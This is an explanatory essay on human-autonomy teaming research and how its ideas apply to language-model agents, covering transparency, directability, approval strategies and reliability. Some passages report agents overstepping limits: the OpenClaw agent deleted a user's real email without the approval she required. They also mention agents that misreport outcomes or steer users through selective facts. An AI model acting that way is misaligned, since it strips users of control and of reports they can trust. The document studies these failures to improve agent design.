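# Human-autonomy teaming ideas in the design of language-model agents

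## Human-autonomy teaming and language-model agents

Human-autonomy teaming is an arrangement in which people and at least one partly self-directed machine work interdependently towards a common goal. The term also refers to the study of such arrangements. This research grew in the 2000s and 2010s out of human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with cockpits, control rooms and other equipment. In most of its experiments, a trained person worked on a simulated military or emergency mission.

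Language-model agents, a different kind of self-directed machine, came into everyday use in the 2020s. In these systems, a language model, which is a program trained on text to produce more text, works over many steps, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools such as a mail account or a web browser, and reading the results. Builders ship these agents with plan previews, clarification requests, approval prompts and stop buttons, often without mentioning that teaming researchers had argued years earlier for the abilities behind these features. How far the earlier research applies to language-model agents is disputed.

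### From automation to team members

Human factors researchers use "automation" to mean a machine doing a narrow, well-defined job that a person used to do, but the person usually stays involved. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues recount in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021) that he or she often becomes the machine's supervisor, and that decades of studies found this supervision adds its own complications.

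Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, rejected the habit of blaming "human error" when a human-machine pairing fails. They argued that many of these systems work only because people adapt to machines that communicate and cooperate badly. They asked designers to build in observability, so that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability, so that people can redirect it fluently when needed. The idea of the machine as a team member was already old by then. Malin and colleagues had described an operator and an intelligent system as a cooperating team in a 1991 NASA report, and the National Academies also date the idea back several decades.

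Lyons and colleagues distinguish a machine teammate from a very good autopilot by comparing two cases. A pilot treats the autopilot as part of the plane's controls and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted wingman, although the pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases. Lyons and colleagues call this difference real but concede that it is in the eye of the beholder, since both machines run on algorithms. These claims are consistent only if the difference lies in how people behave towards the machine, which is roughly what they argue.

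The best-known statement of what a machine partner needs is a short paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. It starts from people working with people. Joint activity, on this account, requires an agreement to work together (the "Basic Compact", usually tacit), mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share. From these come ten demands on a machine:

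1. Enter into the compact, and signal when it can no longer take part.
2. Model what the other participants intend and whether they are in trouble.
3. Be predictable, and predict what others will do.
4. Be directable.
5. Make its own status and intentions obvious.
6. Notice and interpret the signals that others give, such as pauses or a change of pace.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
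8. Plan collaboratively, treating every plan as tentative.
9. Help direct attention to what matters without flooding people with messages.
10. Help keep down the cost of coordinating.

The paper bases its argument on theories of conversation, cockpit research and observation, and reports no experiment. In one Army exercise, a brigade commander phoned a staff officer to check that the officer had seen a change on the shared display, because the display gave the commander no way to tell. In an aircraft, the crew may see no sign that the automation is compensating for ice on a wing until the automation nears the limit of its authority, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared.

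Klein and colleagues also saw that the demands conflict. A machine that adapts more becomes harder to predict, and an alarm with a fixed threshold will usually go off too early or too late. They thought that no automation foreseeable at the time could enter fully into the compact, and that future agents might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models are a good deal less literal-minded than that, which is one reason to reread the list now.

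In the 2010s the Pentagon funded research on these ideas. Its Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative picked seven projects from more than 50 proposals, at an expected cost of about $45 million, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Cost Saving Advancements in Autonomous Technology*. According to Lyons and colleagues, an Air Force system called IMPACT let one operator direct several unmanned vehicles by calling "plays", as a sports coach does, and the operator could change any part of a play. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described infantry squads that moved through desert and mock city blocks while ground and air robots scouted ahead and sent reports to the soldiers' handheld devices. A soldier could act on a report or shift the search area with a few taps.

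NASA researchers took up teaming while exploring whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues (2016) listed two-way dialogue, shared goals, a shared language and trust among the features of a team. Their NASA colleagues Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Teaming*, described a pattern that agent builders may recognise: developers aim for full autonomy, the automation turns out brittle or incomplete, and designers add a person to monitor it. Teaming research was also partly motivated by a wish to need fewer people, since the Pentagon wanted lower operating costs and NASA was exploring smaller crews.

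### The experiments and what they found

By the end of the decade the experiments were numerous and scattered. Thomas O'Neill, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, and his colleagues reviewed them in the journal *Human Factors*, and O'Neill later condensed the review into slides, *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*. The review included 76 empirical studies that fitted its definition of a human-autonomy team. Under that definition, one or more people and one or more autonomous agents depend on each other in their activity and its outcomes, and pursue a common goal. Each member has a distinct role, and the people recognise the machine as a member.

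The review also required the machine to reach at least level five of ten on a standard scale of autonomy, where it proposes an action and carries it out once a person approves. An agent that asks permission before each purchase would just meet this minimum.

In one widely used testbed, typical of teaming studies, a team of three flies a simulated reconnaissance aircraft as pilot, navigator and photographer. One of the three is a machine, or an experimenter posing as one. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the all-human version, in which participants first train on their own tasks, then fly several 40-minute missions together and photograph as many ground targets as they can.

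Other studies have a single operator supervise several vehicles. In one, a program called RoboLeader keeps a convoy properly spaced, suggests a new route when something happens on the road, and changes the route if the operator agrees. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had each participant monitor four agents under different divisions of authority, ranging from the participant deciding everything to the agents acting unless vetoed.

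The machine in such a study has a short, fixed set of functions, and the experimenters know in advance what a good mission looks like, so scoring is easy. Of the 76 studies, 70 measured performance, such as targets found or photographed. Workload was measured in 39, by questionnaire or sometimes by pupil width. Trust was measured in 24 and situation awareness, which is how well a person perceives what is going on, understands it and foresees what comes next, in 23. Only six studies measured whether the person and the machine had compatible representations of the task, so there is little support for an idea that is central to the theory.

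O'Neill and colleagues found that more machine autonomy generally went with better outcomes. The result needs some discounting, because 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy did so mainly by varying how many tasks the machine performed, and a machine that does more leaves the person with less to do. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 104 studies, found that more autonomy is not always better.

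Teams with a machine member mostly did worse than all-human teams. Human teammates volunteered status updates and suggestions, whereas people paired with a machine more often had to ask again for information they needed. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review from October 2026, likewise attributes weaker coordination to machines that fail to anticipate, especially when something unexpected happens.

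More encouragingly, it consistently helped when people and machines practised together. The quality of communication mattered more consistently than the amount. Interdependent tasks also improved results, though that evidence came from a single research group. However, machines were no more useful on hard tasks than on easy ones.

All 76 studies in O'Neill's review used simulations, and O'Neill describes the participants as student teams assembled for the research, with little at stake. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note the same reliance on laboratory studies. O'Neill's literature search ended in May 2020, before language-model agents came into use, so the review's findings apply to them only by analogy.

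### Four ideas

Transparency is how well a machine lets a person grasp its goals, its reasons and what it expects to happen, and a widely used model divides it into three levels along roughly those lines. Klein and colleagues describe a matching complaint about flight computers, which left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) favours showing what a system knows, why it recommends an action, what comes next and how uncertain it is, but warns that indiscriminate disclosure adds workload. Transparency may also make people more likely to follow a system's advice, which helps only if the advice is right. In an experiment by Chien and colleagues, cited by Lyons and colleagues, participants complied twice as often once they saw why a route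 planner recommended diverting a drone.

A person and a machine have shared intent when they have compatible ideas of the goal and of what each plans to do next. Psychologists who study human teams use the term "shared mental models" for teammates' common understanding of the equipment, the task, each other's strengths and weaknesses, and who depends on whom. People have to keep these models aligned through grounding, the small exchanges by which two parties check that they have understood each other, such as repeating an order back, saying "roger that", or phoning a staff officer about a display. An agent's clarification request, a question about something an instruction leaves open, is an attempt at grounding.

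A person can redirect, constrain or stop a directable machine while it works. An off switch alone gives very little of this control. Christoffersen and Woods wanted redirection to be fluent, as it is for the soldier who shifts a robot's search area with a few taps. Klein and colleagues emphasized policies, which are explicit limits on what a machine may do. People can tighten or loosen these limits during operation without rewriting the machine's code or needing its cooperation. For example, a policy might let an agent draft mail but never send it.

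In negotiated task allocation, a person and a machine decide together who does which part of the work, and revise that decision as they go. An older approach assigned tasks beforehand, using lists of what people do better and what machines do better. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues list later approaches in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, including adaptive automation, dynamic task allocation and mixed-initiative interaction. Klein and colleagues treat goals as negotiable too, because a planner that takes in a set of goals and returns a finished plan for every situation does not match how people coordinate.

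### How a language-model agent works

Suppose a person gives an agent access to mail, calendar and a travel account, and types "clear my Friday and rebook my train". The program that runs the agent, which builders often call a harness, combines this instruction with a description of the available tools and sends the text to the language model. Each such request is a model call. The model returns more text, which may be an answer for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the calendar and Friday's date. The harness executes the tool call, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again with everything so far. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call, the harness reaches a limit, or the user stops it.

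An approval request pauses the agent until it gets permission to take one action. The pause fits after the model makes a tool call and before the harness executes it. A plan preview, the list of intended steps that an agent shows before it acts, is weaker than it looks because it is only more text from the model. The agent's later tool calls can depart from the plan unless the builder adds a check.

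The actions in the Friday task differ greatly in how much harm they do if they go wrong. The agent can read the calendar repeatedly without harm. Nobody can unsend a message to colleagues, so if the agent wrongly tells them the meeting is off, it can apologise, but they will already have read the message. Buying a non-refundable ticket spends money that can't be recovered.

The seven-word instruction leaves most of the decisions open. Clearing Friday could mean cancelling, moving or declining the meetings, and the user may have wanted to keep the lunch. The new train might leave on Thursday evening or on Saturday. The steps also depend on each other. If the agent buys the Thursday ticket first and a client then refuses to move Friday's meeting, the user has paid for a trip they can't take. A navigator in the reconnaissance simulator trains for the job and knows what the team has to photograph,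 whereas the user has had no training and may not know what outcome they want until they see a bad one.

There are three competing views of how the older research applies to language-model agents. Some argue that agent builders are reinventing features and repeating mistakes that teaming researchers had already worked through. Others reply that the older frameworks assumed a trained operator, a known mission and a fixed set of functions, so they don't suit agents whose tasks and actions are open-ended. A third group sees previews, questions and approvals as temporary aids for models that are not yet reliable, and wants builders to focus on agents that need people less.

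## The view that agent builders are repeating earlier research

Some researchers argue that people who build language-model agents keep meeting problems that others described decades ago, and solve them again, often less well, because they haven't read the earlier work. Most of these critics come from multi-agent systems research, a branch of computer science that has studied programs that act on their own and have to deal with other programs and with people since the 1980s. The debate tends to merge this field with human factors research, which produced the team experiments and most of the teaming ideas described above, although the two offer agent builders different things.

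### Two older literatures

Multi-agent researchers represent an agent's beliefs, goals and obligations to other agents as data that a program can compute with. Their best-known design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, keeps three separate records. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are outcomes it could pursue, and intentions are the desires it has committed to. A BDI agent drops an intention only when it has reached the goal, when the goal has become impossible, or when something more important displaces it. Because these records are explicit, a programmer can look up why the agent acted as it did. The same approach extends to groups. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a teamwork model that gives several agents a joint plan in software, and applies it in three domains.

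Human factors researchers get their evidence from experiments with people, while a multi-agent paper may involve no people and rely on a proof, a simulation or a working system. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note that in purely multi-agent terms a human is just one more agent, but add that people have their own constraints and capabilities, which human factors researchers study.

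Multi-agent research can give an agent a precise record of what its user has authorised, but only experiments with people can show whether the user reads the approval prompt before clicking "yes". The charge that agent builders neglect earlier research could be fair for multi-agent systems and not for human factors, or the reverse. Most researchers who make the charge write on behalf of multi-agent systems and cite little or no human factors work themselves.

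### New names for old ideas

Botti (2025) makes the charge most plainly in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, arguing that "agentic AI" is a rebranding of the intelligent agent. By 1995 the field had a standard definition of that term: a computing system, situated in some environment, that acts flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. It should respond to changes, take initiative and be able to deal with other agents. An assistant asked to clear a user's Friday fits this definition well. It reads the calendar and reacts to what it finds, splits the instruction into steps that nobody spelled out, and writes to colleagues.

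Botti compares several supposed novelties to earlier research. IBM, for example, illustrates agentic AI with a smart home in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti considers this an ordinary multi-agent system. Likewise, a language model that plans a job and assigns the parts to other models resembles older work on hierarchical planning.

Botti thinks the new names matter because they lead newcomers to overlook decades of literature and repeat old mistakes. He thinks older work on coordination could explain why groups of language-model agents sometimes get stuck in loops of asking each other questions. Agent frameworks from different builders often can't exchange messages, a problem for which agent researchers began issuing communication standards in 1996. This effect of the new names is plausible, but Botti documents no project that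 went wrong because its builders hadn't read the older work.

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues argue that the new literature borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems without the principles, and that large companies' frameworks cite only machine learning research. In one of their examples, an agent is still processing data from another agent, which produces it at random intervals, when a new batch arrives. The standard remedies are to store the new batch or tell the sender to wait. Language-model agents mostly run one after another or in parallel, without this kind of independent timing, so their builders have rarely had to deal with this problem.

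La Malfa and colleagues also cite a survey that traced 37% of failures in systems of several language-model agents to misalignment or poor coordination between the agents, problems of a kind the older field studied. But the figure covers failures between agents, not between agents and users, and it doesn't measure how many of them an older protocol would have prevented.

Other fields also say they studied these problems first. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto from researchers who study how to build software from separately run services, claims twenty-five years of work on "precisely the problems that agentic AI must now solve". Since several fields can make this claim, a more useful test is whether a field can name a method that fixes a particular fault in today's agents.

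### Roles, norms and commitments

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) lists ten concepts from multi-agent research and rates how far current agents use each one. It rates six, including negotiation, trust and norms, as absent, rarely applied or not explicit. It finds the other four, including joint planning and communication between agents, only in a weak or improvised form.

One of their examples shows how an improvised form can cause problems. Suppose you want to avoid a guest who is arriving at your university tomorrow, and your assistant asks the host's assistant when the guest arrives. You want the other assistant to answer only if it already has the time on file, not to write to the guest and explain who is asking. The older agent languages had different message types for these two requests. In ordinary English, "do you know when she gets in?" can mean either.

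Commitments matter once tasks depend on each other. If one agent books a flight and another books the hotel, and the flight agent has to add a day, the hotel agent must extend the stay, or change hotels if the first one is full. Someone also has to tell the user or ask permission. Dignum and Dignum want agents to represent these dependencies explicitly, as shared plans with known obligations. They also want agents to represent roles and norms, with their exceptions and limits, not just a list of prohibitions. For example, people accept that a man speeds when his partner is about to give birth, and a manager can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the manager's home. An assistant should therefore know when to obey an order and when to question it. Dignum and Dignum expect language models to learn such exceptions badly because violations of norms are rare and varied in the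 data, but they don't test this.

Dignum and Dignum's most practical argument is that traditional agents and language models fail differently. A traditional agent that has no suitable action stops and asks the user, whereas a language model nearly always produces something. If the person you want to meet is unavailable, a language-model agent may book an appointment with somebody else, and other agents may act on that booking. You may notice only many steps later, when someone has to work out what to undo. Dignum and Dignum would start from a traditional agent and use a language model for the practical details of complex actions, with the traditional part checking that the result is as expected.

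### Five challenges for agents that work with people

Mirsky and colleagues' paper is part of a report by the community around AAMAS, the conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. It is the most relevant of these works to teaming because it deals with people and agents together. They also make the bluntest accusation, attributing recent security incidents partly to "a failure from the LLM-research community to look back at existing agent literature". They cite the incident that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026, but they don't say which older method would have prevented it, so the example adds little to their case.

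The body of the paper is more careful. It takes a personal assistant with access to a calendar and email, and asks what could go wrong during a busy week. The answer comes as five challenges:

1. Understanding people. Instructions leave things out, so the agent must infer goals, notice when priorities change, and recognise when its interpretation is too uncertain to act on.
2. Managing authority and commitments. Users usually make the outcome they want much clearer than the decisions they want to keep for themselves.
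3. Conveying disagreements and explanations. A dispute about a fact calls for inquiry, whereas a clash of interests may call for negotiation. A fluent explanation can also win acceptance without giving the real basis of a recommendation.
4. Strategic influence and deception. Other people may misstate their constraints to get a better slot, and an assistant can steer its own user by choosing which true facts to mention.
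5. Learning in both directions. The agent should retain corrections, and the user should learn when to rely on it and when to step in.

Much of this overlaps with the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues set out in 2004, which included modelling others' intentions, being directable and renegotiating goals. Mirsky and colleagues don't cite that paper. The overlap supports the view that the problems are old, and the missing citation suggests that multi-agent researchers can also miss work in a neighbouring field.

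Language models still have trouble understanding people, even though they do well on many tests of reasoning about other minds. Their scores change with the wording of the test, and a model can give a plausible account of what someone wants without keeping to it or revising it when new evidence comes in. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can also correctly predict what a partner will do and then fail to act on the prediction.

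The older method is an explicit partner model, a record of what the agent currently thinks a particular person believes and wants. One way to fill it is inverse planning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the goal that would best explain them. In its usual probabilistic form, the rule is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more likely if someone who had it would probably have acted as this person did. Suppose the agent starts by giving equal odds to Thursday evening and Saturday for the user who asked for a new train. It then sees the user move a Thursday dinner to lunchtime, which is four times as likely if they plan to leave that evening. The probability of Thursday rises from 50% to 80%. That may be enough for the agent to search for Thursday trains first, but not to buy a non-refundable ticket.

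Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a language model propose interpretations from conversation and behaviour, and that a structured record store each one with its evidence, uncertainty and history. The record would make it visible when the agent contradicted its own earlier reading, and would help the agent decide when a question is worth the interruption. They offer this as a research direction and present no experiment in which the combination beats a language model alone. They say such an experiment should measure whether the agent anticipates, clarifies and recovers from misunderstandings better over time and with different people.

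### Handing decisions back and forth

The challenge of authority and commitments came up in an older system, the Electric Elves, which served a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how each member had a software assistant that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk. The assistants used Tambe's STEAM model to keep track of obligations, for example that everyone attending a meeting should arrive together.

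The assistant often didn't know where its user was or what they intended, and constant questions would have been a nuisance. Earlier systems usually made a single choice between letting the agent decide by itself and handing the decision to the person and waiting. Scerri and colleagues first tried such a rigid rule, and it failed dramatically. Waiting for a user who didn't answer could hold up a whole team, and the assistant could guess wrong if it decided alone.

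A transfer-of-control strategy replaces the single choice with a planned sequence of moves. A means the agent decides, H means it hands the decision to the human, and D means it changes the arrangements with others to gain time. Under the strategy ADAH, the assistant first tries to decide. If it can't do so in time, it tells the other participants that the meeting will be late and tries again. If it still can't decide, it hands the decision to its user. The order has to be planned ahead because a series of small delays and repeated handovers can do more harm than one long delay at the start.

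The assistant chose a strategy by solving a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The designer specifies the possible situations, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the penalties and rewards. The solution gives the best action in every situation, counting later consequences as well as immediate ones. Here, the penalties applied to wrong decisions by the assistant, delays to the team and changed arrangements. As the penalty for handing over a decision increased, the assistant decided more for itself.

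The assistants made many thousands of these decisions, and Scerri and colleagues report that they were consistently sensible. That is the developers' judgement of a system used in a research group, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with another method. Users also wanted a say in when the assistant should hand over control, so the developers added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action. These constraints are close to the policies that Klein and colleagues recommended two years later.

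Many approval prompts in today's agents amount to strategy H alone, in which the agent asks and then waits. For the train ticket, an agent with a longer strategy might ask, reserve a seat if the site allows it, ask again before the reservation lapses, and leave the ticket unbought if it gets no approval. Mirsky and colleagues want such strategies to take account of whether an action is reversible and whether the person is available. They also want the software that runs the agent to keep a list of outstanding commitments, so that when a step fails, it tells the people affected rather than just calling the model again. In a warning that human factors researchers would recognise, they add that repeated requests wear users out and that handing over a decision achieves nothing if the person lacks the time or knowledge to make it.

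### What the older systems lacked

The Electric Elves applied this reasoning to four kinds of decision: whether a user would be on time for a meeting, whether to stop taking bids for a task, whether a user would be willing to take on a task, and what to order for lunch. The designers had chosen all four and worked out the costs beforehand. The assistant could not handle other requests, such as rebooking a train.

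Holders of this view concede that language models add something new. Botti says that an older agent may know only a fixed library of plans, and that a language model's ability to break an arbitrary instruction into steps is a real leap. Dignum and Dignum write that people had to add all the intelligence in traditional agents by hand. They also admit that the AAMAS community failed to communicate its work, which moves some of the blame away from agent builders. Mirsky and colleagues think language models can now help supply the missing knowledge by proposing facts about a domain or guesses about a partner, provided someone validates them.

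However, the older methods then lose some of their appeal. Their guarantees hold for a particular formal model, and Mirsky and colleagues accept that they may fail when language is misread, information is missing or a tool does something unexpected. If a language model turns "clear my Friday" into the formal goal "cancel every meeting on Friday", the older methods can correctly verify that the agent has reached that goal, even though it cancelled a lunch the user wanted to keep. An explicit record of the goal at least lets the user spot the mistake, if they look at it in time. Critics of the older frameworks disagree on whether they remain useful enough for open-ended requests to justify the effort.

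## The view that open-ended agents break the older frameworks

Some researchers accept that teaming research identified the right problems but doubt that its answers suit open-ended agents, which may handle the same task differently from one day to the next. Four information-systems researchers, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), make this argument most fully in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, a commentary that reasons from earlier studies and adds no new data.

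### Three uncertainties

Lou and colleagues say these agents have "open-ended agency", meaning that an agent can choose and revise its actions, outputs and even objectives in ways that nobody can fully specify beforehand or check afterwards. They see three uncertainties in this.

Trajectory uncertainty is about what the agent will do, since its path takes shape only as results come in. An agent clearing a user's Friday might find that a client can't move a meeting and offer a video call from the train, a step nobody planned. Some steps also limit what comes later. Once the agent has told the client that the user will be travelling, the user can't easily keep the original meeting.

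Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about how far to trust the agent's outputs. Suppose the agent reports that Friday is clear and everyone is happy with the new times. The report would look the same whether the colleagues had agreed or the agent had sent new invitations and treated silence as consent. The user can find out which happened by reading the replies. But whether a 6 a.m. train on Saturday is a good replacement depends on the user's preferences, so it can't be checked against any record.

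Regime uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the capabilities, constraints and objectives that govern an agent's behaviour (its "regime") will stay the same from one job to the next. Suppose an agent has always asked before cancelling a lunch. Then the provider installs a new model, or the agent records in its memory that the user approved the last three cancellations. The next time, the agent cancels the lunch without asking, and the user had no warning that its behaviour would change.

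Human teammates are unpredictable too, but Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability constrain them. For example, a person who cancels a coworker's lunch will have to see that coworker again at work.

The claim about changing objectives has the weakest support. New models, new instructions and growing memories can change what an agent does. Lou and colleagues go further, claiming that agents rebalance their objectives from one episode to the next, but they cite a 2023 field experiment on knowledge workers who used AI, which did not test whether an agent's goals shift.

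### Team situation awareness

Lou and colleagues base their argument on team situation awareness, a theory that Mica Endsley and others developed for human teams. It applies the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and foreseeing) to a group. A team has this awareness when its members' perceptions, interpretations and forecasts are compatible enough for them to act together. Suppose the photographer on a drone team notices the aircraft climbing, understands that the pilot is avoiding a restricted zone, and foresees that the next target will be too far away to photograph. The photographer can then ask for a lower pass before the pilot thinks of it.

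Shared mental models guide which signs people look for, how they interpret them and what they expect from each other. Team members form these models by training together, holding briefings and working side by side. When something surprises them, they discuss it and adjust. The theory therefore assumes that people's understanding becomes more alike through repeated interaction.

Lou and colleagues keep the three levels. In the Friday task, these concern whether the user has noticed that the agent wrote to the client, whether both take "clear" to mean moving meetings, and whether both expect a Thursday train. Lou and colleagues call agreement at the last level "projection congruence", which requires the person and the agent to expect similar futures and weigh competing goals in similar ways. To measure it, they want agents to record the inputs they used, the intent they inferred and the next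 steps they considered. These records would help only if they matched what the agent went on to do, which builders can't assume.

They do doubt that repeated updating will correct misunderstandings, and they give several reasons:

- An agent can revise its picture of a task faster than a person can follow.
- A small early misreading gets built into later steps.
- A plausible intermediate result can anchor the user, who then stops looking for alternatives.
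- The agent learns from the user's replies, but its own earlier outputs have already shaped those replies.
- A correction may stop working once the agent's regime changes.

Suppose the agent takes "clear" to mean "cancel". It reports that it has cleared three meetings and asks whether to offer the other two people Tuesday or Wednesday. The user assumes the agent moved the first three and answers "Wednesday". The agent treats the answer as approval of everything so far and cancels Friday's remaining calls. Both sides now have more confidence in the arrangement and less reason to check it, even though their understandings have diverged further.

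Such an exchange could easily happen, but Lou and colleagues do not show that it is common. Their evidence on anchoring comes from studies of people taking advice from algorithms, and most of those algorithms are bounded systems, which they say agents no longer are. In O'Neill's review of older experiments, practising together consistently helped, so convergence has some experimental support, though only with simpler machines. Lou and colleagues suggest a suitable test, which is to follow the same people and agents over many sessions and measure whether their expectations converge, drift or oscillate.

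Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe a milder problem. At Microsoft Research, they studied a small scientific team, a machine-learning team and their own work with agents. They argue that goals, plans and roles can remain recorded while their meaning for the current work changes, so people and agents have to rebuild their understanding at important moments. They call the cases illustrative and acknowledge that the framework is untested. They argue that misunderstanding grows when nobody repairs it, whereas Lou and colleagues worry that trying to repair it may make things worse.

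### What the older experiments took for granted

The older experiments generally assumed a bounded task, countable actions, stable machine behaviour, a trained operator and a shared display. Language-model agents violate these assumptions to different degrees.

In the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, the agents had a bounded task, which was to detect objects that were each a friendly, neutral or enemy target. The assumption of a bounded task fails for a general assistant that accepts any typed request, but it still holds for a narrower product, such as an agent that only rebooks trains.

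Rebensky and colleagues could list the possible actions because the same decision kept recurring, so they could define four levels of autonomy by who labelled the target and who could overrule the label. An agent's tools can also be listed, but "send mail" covers every message anyone could write. A rule that requires approval for sending mail applies equally to a thank-you note and a letter of resignation.

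*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* reports that experimenters trained the operators in the reconnaissance simulator as part of sessions lasting about 6.5 hours. An agent's user usually gets no training. But users know their own calendar and colleagues better than a student knows a simulated mission, so they lack knowledge of the agent more than of the task.

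A shared display, such as the mission map that Rebensky's participants and agents updated, lets a person see the state of the work. An agent's user often sees only a chat window and a final report. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test for monitoring programs that look for important choices a long-running agent never told the user about, such as an assumption it made when the requirements were incomplete. Builders can fix much of this, because the harness already records every tool call. Missing displays are also an old complaint, as in the case of the brigade commander who had to phone his staff officer.

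### Why an agent's behaviour varies

The assumption of stable behaviour is the hardest to restore. One cause of variation is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random instead of always taking the likeliest. All later text depends on that draw, so a small difference early in a run can lead to different actions.

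In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat the same desktop tasks and found that an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, even with the same model. They attribute this to randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's approach, so removing the randomness alone would not make an agent dependable.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistent an agent's results are. They run each task several times and compute

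consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. They then average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task, or always fails, scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With an 80% success rate the score is only 0.36, so an agent can be fairly capable and still hard to predict. Across 15 models, released over about 24 months, they found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, a broader measure that includes this one. Newer models may do better.

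Random errors are harder to work with than regular ones. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, participants defended cities from missiles in a video game while an agent helped them aim. Some agents missed in a consistent direction and others missed at random. Predictable agents improved trust, performance and mental workload, presumably because players can learn to correct an aim that is always off in the same direction. The experiment supports the claim that stability matters, but it also shows that some earlier researchers did study erratic machines.

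Long runs cause a different problem, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run gets long, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which builders call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped specifications of what to build. Yet forcing compaction at different points barely changed scores on coding tests. The agent can read the project's files again, but the user's instructions may exist only in the conversation.

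Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, met this problem in February 2026. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but the agent deleted mail in her real one. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process. This is her own diagnosis of one incident, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies the same failure in controlled tests, with 750 cases for each compaction method. It also offers a partial remedy, a program that stores the user's constraints separately from the summary, which is the kind of explicit record that multi-agent researchers would recognise.

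The third cause is that a provider can change the model behind a product at any time without telling users, whereas researchers can keep the machine in an experiment the same from one session to the next. Lou and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) on how ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time. After such a change, the practice that helped teams in the older experiments may lose some of its value, although Lou and colleagues don't measure how much. Providers could avoid part of the problem by announcing changes or letting users keep an older version.

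### Feigh's middle position

Feigh (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming with Generative AI*, takes a middle position. In this three-page white paper from Georgia Tech, she asks whether teaming with generative AI is a new field, and answers that it deserves its own label but inherits a great deal. Seven things stay largely the same:

- the work environments
- the need for transparency
- the measures, such as workload, trust and team performance
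- the make-up of the teams, usually one person and one machine
- the roles people play in the experiments
- the use of simulated or physical settings
- the basic ideas about how automation can adapt and what should trigger it

She then names four differences:

1. Generative AI can adapt to its teammates' strengths, weaknesses and preferences far more than earlier automation could. Feigh considers this the basis of teaming, as opposed to mere interaction.
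2. It can do a wider range of tasks, and unexpected behaviour is more likely.
3. Researchers need new measures, for example of how well a machine communicates in both directions.
4. People expect more of it, including ethical behaviour and a desire not to fail its human teammates.

Feigh says she wrote the list quickly to start a conversation, and most of it describes what researchers do. They still use the old trust questionnaires, but this doesn't show that the questionnaires suit the new machines, and her own third difference suggests they are not enough. The need for transparency is the main item that concerns people and machines more than research methods, and she asserts it without new evidence.

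Feigh's second difference resembles trajectory uncertainty. She sees an agent that adapts by learning its user's preferences as a better teammate, but Lou and colleagues worry that it will act on preferences it has inferred and the user never stated. Feigh's list doesn't mention silent model changes.

### From automating tasks to automating intentions

In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) attributes the break to a different change, from task automation to "intentionality automation". Earlier automation carried out tasks that people specified. With an agent, the user states an outcome and some constraints, and the machine decides which tasks will achieve it.

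He describes two resulting gaps. The open-loop gap is the lack of continuous feedback about what the agent is doing and why, which lets its work drift from the user's intent. The metacognitive gap is the difference between how well users think they understand and control the work and how well they actually do. As evidence for the second gap, he cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in which AI assistance improved people's performance on reasoning tasks but also made them overestimate themselves. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately. The experiment didn't involve agents working over many steps, but if the same holds for them, general training in AI will not by itself make users good supervisors.

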